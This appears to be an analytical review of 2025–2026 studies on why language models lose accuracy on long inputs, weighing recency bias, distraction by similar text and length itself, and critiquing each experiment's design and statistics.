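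This is some of the best evidence for a length effect in recent models, because the effect grew with the amount of text and the models are unlikely to mistake a play for part of a math problem. But length is not the only thing that shortens reasoning. On the science questions, solving a different problem earlier in the same conversation shortened the reasoning of four of the five models more than the plays did, although the earlier problem probably added far less text. The models may reason less whenever the input contains anything besides the problem.

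### Long tasks in 2026

Scores on realistic tasks show that models still performed worse on long inputs in 2026, but they do not show why. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured one of the steepest declines. They tested models as agents, which use software tools to gather information and complete a task. One task is to find every final exam in a student's course pages and emails and enter each one in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the material to search grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

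Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material, 34.0% with 128,000 and 14.7% with 256,000. From 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3% and Kimi K2 Thinking from 74.7% to 2.7%. Stronger models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The longer tasks in Zeng and colleagues' study also required more work, although the researchers describe their design as isolating the effect of context length. An agent with more courses and emails to search must make more tool calls, combine more facts and ignore more distracting messages. Some inputs also exceeded a model's context window, which was 200,000 tokens for Claude and 130,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The testers cut off the oldest part of those inputs, so some failures on the largest tasks may be due to the missing text.

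The errors varied. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a store, found none that met the criteria and stopped, although the store had more than 200. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Stopping early resembles the shortened reasoning in the Shakespeare experiment, but this agent also had more to do.

Agents scored higher when they could write programs to process the material. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, and Claude's rose from 34.0% to 49.3% with Anthropic's version of the method. The programs keep the context shorter by returning only their results to the model, but they also search and count more reliably than the model does step by step.

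The same uncertainty affects a test in which the model did not have to search for anything. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave two models 100 real software bugs, each in a 64,000-token input containing every file the correct fix would change. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs in a single attempt, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. GPT-5-nano fixed 31% when it worked as an agent in many small steps, and its full history usually stayed under 30,000 tokens.

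Raju and colleagues conclude that long inputs exceed what these models can effectively reason about. But many of the failed fixes had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist, and an agent can run the code and correct such mistakes. The study did not give the models one try with only the necessary files, so it does not show how many of the bugs they could fix without the extra text.

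## Whether position matters when the surrounding text is harmless

If recency bias causes the errors, moving the evidence to the end should help regardless of what else the input contains, whereas if distraction causes them, the move should matter only when the surrounding text resembles the evidence. *Lost in the Middle* tested this only in part, because even its easier filler was made up of Wikipedia passages, as was the evidence. A fuller test needs filler unrelated to the task.

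### Nine models and three kinds of filler

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test, the Context Rot Evaluation, in May 2026. They put a GSM8K math problem in the middle or at the very end of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The filler was other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, other GSM8K problems without them, or prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each combination of position, filler and length had 50 problems. The researchers first tested five models, then newer releases from four of the five developers.

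The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a 64,000-token input (60,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2).

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered questions | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |

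MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell sharply only when the problem was in the middle of the input and the rest of the input was worked solutions. With neutral prose instead, the model solved 98% of the problems at the end and all of them in the middle. With worked solutions, it solved 96% at the end and 8% in the middle. These results largely fit the distraction explanation, but distraction alone would also predict errors at the end, where the same worked solutions filled the rest of the input.

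Qwen 2.5-7B is the main exception. In neutral prose, moving the problem to the middle lowered its score by 4 points at 8,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 30 at 64,000, when the researchers combined two random samples. Nothing in a news article competes with a math problem, so this is the study's best evidence for an effect of position alone. GLM-4.7-FlashX's loss of 14 points could be chance. The other three models' scores changed by at most 4 points in neutral prose at every length.

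The losses did not always grow with input length. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12, 24 and 88 points among worked solutions as inputs grew, but 76, 20 and 94 among unanswered questions. Kimi k2.5's loss among unanswered questions shrank from 54 points at 8,000 tokens to 36 at 64,000.

The newer models did better with worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points of their accuracy at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. Among unanswered questions, all four still lost between 18 and 54 points. Zhang and colleagues report no results in neutral prose for these models, so the study doesn't establish whether position alone affects them.

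### Which question the model should answer

Most tests of position keep the question at the end and move only the evidence. Context Rot Evaluation moves the whole problem, including its question, so an input with the problem in the middle ends in filler. When that filler consists of unanswered math questions, the prompt has to identify the one the model should answer. The paper's appendices do not include the prompts, so readers cannot check whether or how they did this.

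The prompt must have contained some cue about which problem to solve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the right one in 82% of the 64,000-token inputs full of unanswered questions, and it could hardly have done that by guessing. But the cue may have been easy to miss. If it was an instruction at the start of the input, for example, the model's errors could have come from overlooking the instruction rather than the problem.

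When the filler problems come with worked solutions, there is less doubt about which problem to solve, because only the target lacks a solution. At 8,000 tokens, every wrong answer Qwen gave with the target in the middle was the answer to the last filler problem. Chance cannot explain this match, because that answer is one particular number. Qwen had apparently repeated or reworked the text just before its response, as expected under an extreme recency bias.

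When the filler consisted of unanswered questions, 57% of Qwen's wrong answers at that length matched the answer to some filler problem, but only 5% matched the last one. For MiMo-v2-Flash, the figures were 77% and 3%. So these models were not simply answering the last question they read. They may have started answering the list from the top, since responses hit the output limit more often where more answers matched the filler. Doubling the limit to 4,096 tokens changed accuracy by at most 6 points, but 4,096 tokens is still too few to answer the hundred or more questions that even the shortest input probably contained.

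Across the first five models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle of the input matched a filler problem's answer, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that interference from the filler was a major source of error. Some matches are accidental, because the answers are mostly small whole numbers and a longer input contains more of them. With worked solutions, the share of Qwen's wrong answers at the end that matched a filler answer rose from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 36% at 32,000. Those rates rest on few errors, since Qwen got only about one problem in ten wrong there.

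The researchers say that the effect seen with unanswered questions as filler might be better described as interference from similar questions than as sensitivity to position, and that their evidence does not fully separate the two. They also note that with 50 problems, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%, and that most of the 64,000-token results come from a single random sample. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in the middle of the unanswered questions was 76% in one sample and 90% in another. With worked solutions as filler, after correction for multiple tests, only six of the 27 changes were statistically significant, including the large drops in accuracy for Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash at 64,000 tokens.

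A second task shows that putting the target question last does not always keep accuracy high. Using multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, Zhang and colleagues put the target after other unanswered questions, at the end of an 8,000-token input. Accuracy fell from 90% without filler to 46% with it for Qwen, from 100% to 54% for MiMo-v2-Flash and from 96% to 68% for GLM-4.7-FlashX. They suspect that the models confused the answer options of different questions. Recency bias cannot explain these errors, because the target was the last question in the input.

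### What a second copy adds

At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. This was almost certain to happen, because both inputs end with the problem. The result shows that the models could still solve the problem and that the copy in the middle did no harm, but it does not explain why the middle copy was not enough on its own.

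Putting both copies in the middle is more informative. The next table gives accuracy in percent at 8,000 tokens for five of the nine models. The filler was worked solutions for Qwen and unanswered questions for the others.

| Model | One copy, middle | Two copies, middle | One copy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k2.5 | 40 | 92 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 22 | 70 | 98 |
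| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 90 |

Kimi k2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered almost completely when the problem was repeated, although it was no nearer the end. The repetition may have made clear which question to answer, since the other questions presumably appeared only once. Much of the apparent position effect in these two models may therefore have come from ambiguity about the task. Qwen gained nothing from the second copy and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained very little, so for them the end position itself made the difference. The benefit of repetition alone ranged from nothing to nearly the whole recovery, depending on the model, which adds to the doubt about Replay in Task Haystack.

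At 64,000 tokens, the researchers tested adding a copy of the problem at the end of the input on the four models that had lost accuracy among worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 again came within 2 points of their accuracy with the problem placed at the end. Qwen scored 84%, compared with 94% for that placement, and GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 78%, compared with 90%. These gaps are five and six problems out of 50, so they are weak evidence that the remedy fails in longer inputs.

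### Asking for the latest value

Another way to test the two explanations against each other is to put the right answer late in the input, after the competing text. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories get in the way of newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of this effect for language models. The model reads a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock", "landform: moraine" and "visual art: Basquiat", then must give the latest value in each category. The stream has 46 categories in shuffled order, with 3 to 400 values each. Recency bias should help the model succeed because it favors later values, whereas interference from the outdated values should make it fail.

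Every model's accuracy fell toward zero as the number of updates grew, dropping by roughly the same number of points with each doubling. Larger models declined more slowly. When there were few updates, wrong answers tended to be values from just before the latest update. With more updates, models gave much older values and eventually values that had never appeared.

Greater distance from the question cannot explain the decline. In a shuffled stream of 46 categories with $n$ values each, the average number of updates that follow a category's latest value is about

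$$\frac{45n}{n+1}$$

This comes to 41 with 10 values per category and 45 with 400, so the right answers stay about as close to the question as the number of outdated values grows.

The input also gets longer, so Wang and Sun added a control in which the stream stayed the same and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories but scored below 5% with all 46. They conclude that interference, not length, limits performance. The control shows that a long input alone did not make the model fail, but it varies the number of answers the model must give, not the amount of competing text. The two categories each had at least 124 outdated values, which barely reduced accuracy. Errors seem to start when a model has to keep many categories apart in one response.

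Wang and Sun's attempts to reduce the interference provide better evidence that old values compete with current ones. Telling the models to forget all earlier values of a category raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered among the values just before that instruction. It worked much better to insert a made-up exchange, in which the user asked about the current values, the assistant replied and the user asked it to track a new set of updates. With this break 120 updates before the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it otherwise did on 30 to 45. The old updates were still there and the right answers were no nearer the end, so the model probably did better because it gave less weight to text before the break.

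In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models, all since superseded, for either the first or the latest value in each category, using the same inputs for both questions. With three values per category, average accuracy was 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over the whole range, every model did better on the first value, the reverse of what recency bias predicts. Of the errors on the latest value, 56% were other values from the right category.

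The first values may also have been easier to find because each stream seems to begin with one value for each of the 46 categories. A model could find all the first values in that block, whereas the latest values were scattered among outdated ones. The comparison would be fairer if each stream ended with a similar block of the latest values.

Some of the individual scores also look odd. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model's accuracy as an area under a curve, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values but 22.0 for latest values, which is what a model would get if it answered every question correctly with three values per category and none correctly with ten or more. A problem with the format of the answers could cause such a sudden drop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values, so a large gap is not inevitable.

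### Crossing length, position and similarity

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* has the most complete design for this question. For one of its experiments, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* combines four input lengths, ten positions for the evidence, four levels of distractor similarity (none, low, high and conflicting) and four types of reasoning. With five examples of each combination, that makes 3,200 inputs. The experiment measures how much of the benefit of the evidence survives in the full input:

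$$\frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{alone}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is the score with the full input, $S_{\text{none}}$ is the score without any evidence, and $S_{\text{alone}}$ is the score with only the evidence. A result of 1 means the surrounding text did not lower the score, and 0 means the evidence did not raise it.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
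|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |

The paper does not break these results down by distractor similarity, but the effect of similarity can be inferred from the extreme averages. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.000 when the evidence was in any of the first eight tenths of the input and 1.000 when it was in the last tenth. Because the measure runs from 0 to 1, an average of 0 means that the model failed at every level of similarity, even without distractors. An average of 1 means that even conflicting statements did no harm when the evidence came last. Taken at face value, these results depended only on the position of the evidence, not on the content of the surrounding text.

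But there is reason to doubt this result. Multiplying Qwen3-14B's figures by the input length gives about 4,900 tokens for inputs of 8,000 tokens, and about 4,800 for inputs of 16,000 and 32,000. The other two models give between 4,300 and 5,200. All three performed as if they could process only about the last 5,000 tokens. The same pattern would appear if the software running them had cut off the start of each input.

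The paper reports a window setting of 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented most such cuts. On a separate synthetic test with the same four lengths, the two Qwen models answered 76% and 77% of the questions correctly from the full input, which would be surprising if they had seen only the last 5,000 tokens there too. So either the input was cut in only some of the runs, or these models' accuracy depends exceptionally strongly on position in this one task. A count of the tokens each model processed would show which is true. Without it, the experiment is poor evidence that position matters among harmless filler.

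### A shift toward yes or no

A position effect can also appear when a model uses the evidence equally well wherever it appears in the input. *When Long Contexts Break Logic* (Sainath, ICLR 2026 workshop) tested three open models on yes-or-no logic problems. A model might fail to use the premises, fail to combine them, or lean toward one of the two answers.

Suppose the evidence raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 2 when the right answer is yes, and lowers it by 2 when the right answer is no. Without any leaning, the model is always right. If the rest of the input adds a leaning of 3 toward "no", the totals become −1 and −5. The model then always outputs "no" and is right on half of a balanced test, although the evidence affects it as strongly as before.

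Sainath measured a model's leaning toward yes or no by using a control prompt with the same format and length but without the content of the evidence, and subtracting its score. Many apparent failures of logic came from a badly placed threshold between yes and no. Simple corrections raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several rules of inference. The correction a model needed also depended on whether the evidence was at the front, in the middle, at the end or interleaved with other text. Moving the evidence can therefore change the model's leaning as well as its use of the evidence.

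If a true-or-false test such as that of Levy and colleagues does not control for a model's leaning toward one answer, differences between positions could come from that leaning or from a change in how well the model does the task. This objection does not apply to the math results in Context Rot Evaluation, because the answers there are numbers.

### Why the end protects some answers and not others

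MiMo-v2-Flash behaves like the earlier softmax example, in which greater distance slightly reduced the attention on the evidence among neutral passages but removed most of it among hard distractors. A model can thus have a position bias that has no visible effect in neutral filler but severely reduces accuracy among similar text. A tester who uses only neutral filler will miss this bias, and one who varies the filler but not the position will attribute the whole loss to distraction.

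Late evidence was nearly always safe in the math problems but not in the update streams, perhaps because only the streams require the model to choose among similar values. A math problem at the end of the input is complete, so the model can solve it without looking back at anything else. In an update stream, the model has to look back past the question at many values with the same label, and only their order distinguishes the right one. Placing the right value late brings it closer to the question but leaves the older values just as similar to it.

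## Whether length does harm when nothing competes with the evidence

If distraction causes the errors, a model should find a fact among 30,000 tokens of random words as easily as it finds the fact alone, but if length causes them, it should do worse. The best evidence for length came from Du and colleagues, who masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it and found that accuracy still fell. In November 2026, Liu repeated that experiment and added a comparison in which the same filler stays visible.

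### One fact in four kinds of input

Each of Liu's inputs contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", placed at a random depth, and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu supplied the opening words of the answer and recorded the probability that the model gave to the right four digits. Each trial had four versions of the input.

| Version | What surrounds the evidence |
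|---|---|
| Short | Nothing |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51 |
| Masked | Filler hidden from attention, with its positions still counted |

The three long versions had the same length and kept the evidence in the same place. Liu measured the harm by comparing the probability of the right code in the short version with its probability in a long one:

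$$\text{loss} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

A loss of 0 means the surrounding text did no harm. A loss of 0.69 means the text halved the probability of the right code, and a loss of 2.3 means the text cut it to a tenth.

The five open models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Liu tested all five at up to 2,048 tokens and some of them on longer inputs. The next table gives the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral filler.

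| Version | Median loss | Probability left, as a share of the short version's |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Accuracy at this length was 96% to 99% with the three kinds of neutral filler visible. Hiding the same filler cut accuracy to between 48% and 54%. The difference was 46 points with random numbers.

Neutral filler also did almost no harm to three of the other models, but Liu tested them with at most 4,000 tokens of it. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, had a loss of 0.57 at 2,048 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 91%. The finding that 32,000 tokens of neutral text are harmless is therefore based on one small model.

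### Why hiding the filler does harm

The evidence is equally far from the question in the visible and masked inputs, and the visible input gives the model thousands more tokens to read. So neither distance nor the number of visible tokens explains why the model did badly only on the masked input. The remaining difference is the empty gap between the evidence and the question. During training, whenever the model could attend to a token 30,000 positions back, it could also attend to all the tokens in between.

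Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which all five models use, may make such a gap hard to handle. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key vector, some quickly and others slowly. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show that a change of distance alone can reverse which of two words a query matches better. In their illustration, the query "country" matches "France" better than "chair" at one distance but worse at another.

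A model can learn to cope with these changes only in the arrangements that occur in its training. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) notes that models with RoPE work reliably only at distances they have trained on. Liu stayed within each model's context window, so the models had probably seen such distances in training, if rarely, but not with nothing in between.

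Another possible reason is that visible filler tokens after the evidence can attend to it and pass on some of its content, and masking removes that route. Liu's experiment does not test this. In either case, the harm comes from a condition that ordinary inputs never create, so Du and colleagues' masked results are a poor estimate of how much length harms performance in practice.

The harm from masking also varied between models. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a loss of only 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 1.20 for the larger Qwen model.

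Liu also repeated the masking test on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 30,000 masked tokens between each question and its answer options, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points, much as Du and colleagues had found. But Liu did not test these questions with more than 4,096 tokens of visible filler. The gap between question and options may account for all or only part of the drop.

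### When the question has no right answer

On the competing version, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but this is weak evidence that distraction does enormous harm, because the question has no determinate answer. The list of 51 nouns includes the one in the question, so some of the filler sentences give another code for the river, and nothing in the input marks one of these codes as the true one. The test counts the model as wrong whenever it gives a code other than the one Liu designated.

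If an input contains $n$ conflicting statements, a model that divides its probability evenly among the $n+1$ codes gives each $1/(n+1)$, so its loss is $\ln(n+1)$. No model could do better on average, because it can raise the probability of one code only by lowering the others, and nothing in the input indicates which code is correct. The table compares this minimum with the losses Liu reports for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

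| Conflicting statements | Reported loss | Even guessing, $\ln(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | 1.95 or more |

The reported losses exceed the minimum by about 0.7 to 1.5, but this excess does not necessarily indicate error. If a model consistently gave 93% of its probability to the earlier of two conflicting codes and 7% to the later one, its average loss would be 1.37, the figure reported for one conflicting statement. That preference is no worse than an even split, because the input gives no reason to choose either code.

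The comparison is rough because the loss is relative to the short version, in which the model may not have been fully certain, and because the last row combines inputs with different numbers of conflicting statements. Some of the excess could also be real distraction, if the model gave probability to the codes of other nouns. Liu has released the data for every trial, so other researchers could check which codes the models preferred.

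The accuracy results support the same conclusion. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens with at least one conflicting statement, the five models were right between 25% and 52% of the time. Uniform guessing would score about 35% if each length had the same number of trials. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained 50.5 conflicting statements on average. With that many, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 3.9, which is most of the 4.76 that Liu reports at this length.

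*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Gemma-3-4B had to find a code among 50 other sentences, some of which gave a different code in identical wording. It was right in 10 of 15 trials with one such sentence, 5 with two, 6 with three and 1 with five. Choosing at random among the codes would give about 7.5, 5, 4 and 2.5. When the competing codes had a different label, such as "backup code", the model made no mistakes.

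Liu's models also performed well when the input included sentences of the same form about other nouns. Without a conflicting statement, accuracy was 97% to 100% on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, although average loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.34. In a separate test, Liu inserted up to five sentences about other nouns, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

Liu could not measure the effect of such distractors on longer inputs, because every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a conflicting statement. The test with 300 records about fictional characters avoids this problem, and records of the same form lowered accuracy in that test. GPT-4.1 cited the right record even in the two cases where it answered wrongly, so its errors came after it had found the evidence.

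Liu's experiment is therefore much better evidence that neutral length does little harm to retrieval than that distraction does a lot.

### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

Liu also tested whether the loss follows how much attention the evidence receives. For each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads that attended most to the evidence in the short version. The measure, $a^{*}$, is the share of attention from the prompt's last token that goes to the evidence, averaged over these heads. It was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short inputs and between 0.17 and 0.31 in the competing ones.

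Across 126,473 trials, $\ln(1/a^{*})$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A model may therefore perform well with a good deal of competing text, then suddenly start to fail as more is added.

All of these trials used inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, so length could explain little of the variance. On inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variance in two models, while length explained 2% to 3%.

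The conflicting statements create a problem here too, because attention on the designated evidence and the probability of its code would fall together even in a model that used its input perfectly. If three identical sentences with different codes share the attention equally, each gets a third of it, and a model that guesses evenly gives each code a third of its probability. In inputs without conflicting statements, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, although the losses there were so small that there was little to explain.

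In July, Dangal and Shakya (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, that the decay of attention with distance does not predict retrieval accuracy across models. They measured how quickly attention falls over distances of 5 to 100 tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. In a separate test, a model read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. The table gives their results at a distance of 80 tokens.

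| Model | Fall in attention since 5 tokens | Right name ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Of LLaMA and OPT, the model whose attention fell more also retrieved less. Attention decay would predict this, although Dangal and Shakya say the opposite. GPT-2 fits the same pattern, but three models are too few to establish a relationship, especially as GPT-2 is a tenth of the size of the others.

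Comparisons within each model provide better evidence. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's score rose from 36% to 84% while its average attention fell. But greater distance also moved the facts further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

Liu's result could hold even if average attention predicts nothing. Attention averaged over every head at a given distance includes many heads that do not retrieve evidence. Liu instead measured attention to the evidence, in selected heads and in the same trial as the answer. Dangal and Shakya also raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens, and found no overall improvement. Their result shows that moving attention does not always help, but they did not move it to the evidence.

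*LongCrafter* (2026) comes closer to comparing models on Liu's measure. It trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of long-input exercises. The versions that gave the most attention to the evidence also retrieved it almost perfectly from every position, while one of the others fell to about 40% accuracy at its worst. But the training may have improved attention and accuracy separately. To show that attention causes the better retrieval, someone would have to change the attention on the evidence without changing the rest of the model.

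### Spaces are not ordinary filler

The strongest remaining evidence for length in Liu's results comes from MMLU. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on inputs of 4,096 tokens.

| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0 |

Adding spaces lowered the score by 23.1 points, while adding neutral text of the same length lowered it by 1.6. The 1.6-point drop could easily be due to chance. Length alone cannot explain the 23.1-point drop, because the neutral text was just as long.

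Du and colleagues used spaces because they carry little information and are a natural separator. But a long run of one token has an unusual effect inside a model. The first token of an input normally receives far more attention than its content warrants, a pattern called an attention sink. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later layer then greatly enlarge its internal values, which attracts attention from then on.

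In a long run of identical tokens, the first layer marks the repeated tokens as well, so they also draw abnormally high attention. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the model's internal state at the last repeated token approaches its state when that token is the entire input. The effect occurred in Llama and Mistral models, the two families Du and colleagues used for their main tests. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that repeating one token throughout the input dispersed the sink in Llama and Mistral models, while random tokens left it in place. Random words are therefore closer to neutral filler than spaces are.

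Neither study tested spaces inside a question, so the link to the lost accuracy is still a guess. The lengths do not fit well either. In Llama-2, 500 repetitions were enough to bring the first layer's output close to its output for a single token, but Liu's Qwen model lost no accuracy to spaces at 2,048 tokens. Yona and colleagues developed a correction that suppresses the effect of repeated tokens. Rerunning the tests with spaces using that correction would show how much of the loss comes from repetition.

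If much of it does, Du and colleagues' test with spaces in front of the evidence is less convincing. It was their only test of visible tokens with distance held constant. The same layout with ordinary words instead of spaces would be a fairer test.

### Reasoning after irrelevant text

Length could still harm reasoning even if it does not harm retrieval. Liu's task is about as easy as retrieval can be, since the question repeats the wording of the evidence and the model only has to copy four digits. A model that must combine facts or check a calculation has more ways to fail.

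Grade-school math does not show a clear difference. When Zhang and colleagues placed the problems in neutral prose, MiMo-v2-Flash solved nearly all of them, which leaves almost no room for a length effect in this model. Qwen 2.5-7B lost accuracy in the neutral prose, but the loss depended on the problem's position.

Harder problems do show one, as Rodionov and colleagues found when they put Shakespeare before Olympiad-level math. They also ran two of their models with mathematical lemmas and proofs in place of the plays:

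| Model | Problem alone (%) | After Shakespeare (%) | After lemmas and proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 68.0 |

Mathematical text did about as much harm as a play, although it resembles the problem far more. This is hard to explain by distraction, and recency bias cannot explain it either, because the problem came last in every case.

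The added text also raised the models' confidence in their own work. Rodionov and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same unfinished solutions with and without 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before them, and asked it to rate its confidence. It chose the highest level for 62% of the solutions without the added text and 90% with it. A model that is overconfident in an unfinished solution may be less likely to check it, which could explain why reasoning becomes shorter on long inputs.

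Shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy much, however. On programming problems, the plays shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 24% and gpt-oss-120b's by 33%, but accuracy fell by only 2 points and 1 point, respectively.

Restoring the length of a model's reasoning did not fully restore its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, on problems preceded by irrelevant text. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened its reasoning by 29% and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards, the plays shortened its reasoning by only 2% but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the two losses differ by only about four problems. The shortening therefore seems to be mostly a tendency that training can change, and the cause of the lost accuracy is still unclear.

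Wu, Du and Peng's tests of RoPE across 49 task settings suggest one reason why the two kinds of task might respond differently to length. Reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversals, in which distance changes which of two tokens a query matches better. Retrieval tasks suffered mainly because attention scores did not distinguish neighboring positions well enough. On the tasks that improved most, rescaling the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions without retraining raised accuracy by 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains do not show that position encoding causes the losses in Rodionov and colleagues' much larger models.

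### What a test on large models would need

Liu's retrieval results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, while the best evidence of harm to reasoning comes from models with 27 billion or more. No experiment described here tested both retrieval and reasoning on the same large model with the same visible filler. Such an experiment could use one set of facts for both tasks, with one question that can be answered from a single fact and another that requires the model to combine several.

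The test's neutral filler should be ordinary prose and random words rather than one repeated token, and its distractors should leave the question with exactly one right answer. At every length, the evidence should appear next to the question in some inputs and far from it in others. The test would also need many more trials than most of these studies ran. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% takes about 1,100 trials in each condition, compared with 50 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

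Measuring attention requires access to a model's internal computations, so outside researchers can't do it for the leading commercial models. It can also require a lot of memory. For a 32,000-token input, the complete attention weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take up about 2 terabytes. Memory requirements like this limited the attention measurements in *Context Poisoning* to ten trials per condition. Liu's measure uses only the attention weights for the last token of the prompt, which would take up less than 100 megabytes for the same model. But a reasoning model may attend to the evidence at any point in thousands of tokens of reasoning, so researchers would have to sample attention throughout the answer, as *LongCrafter* did.

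Many newer models use sparse attention, in which the model selects a few blocks of text and ignores the rest. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that one such design, NSA, retrieved less accurately as inputs grew. Its attention stayed about as concentrated, but it became worse at selecting the block that contained the evidence. For these models, measuring how widely attention is spread would not detect this failure, so the experiment would have to record how highly the model ranked the evidence.

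## Whether removing text helps because it distracts or because it is long

Many systems search a collection of documents, put the results in a model's input and filter out passages that look unhelpful. Filtering can remove distracting passages, but it also shortens the input and tends to bring the evidence closer to the question. If the answers improve, the improvement is therefore consistent with distraction, input length and recency bias, although distraction is the usual explanation.

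Separating the effect of distraction from that of length requires holding one quantity fixed while changing another. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents but not the number of tokens. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) replaced similar passages with less similar ones, and *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with whole documents. Gao and colleagues varied both the content and the length of the filler, and Arjmandi compared cuts that kept the evidence with cuts that ignored it.

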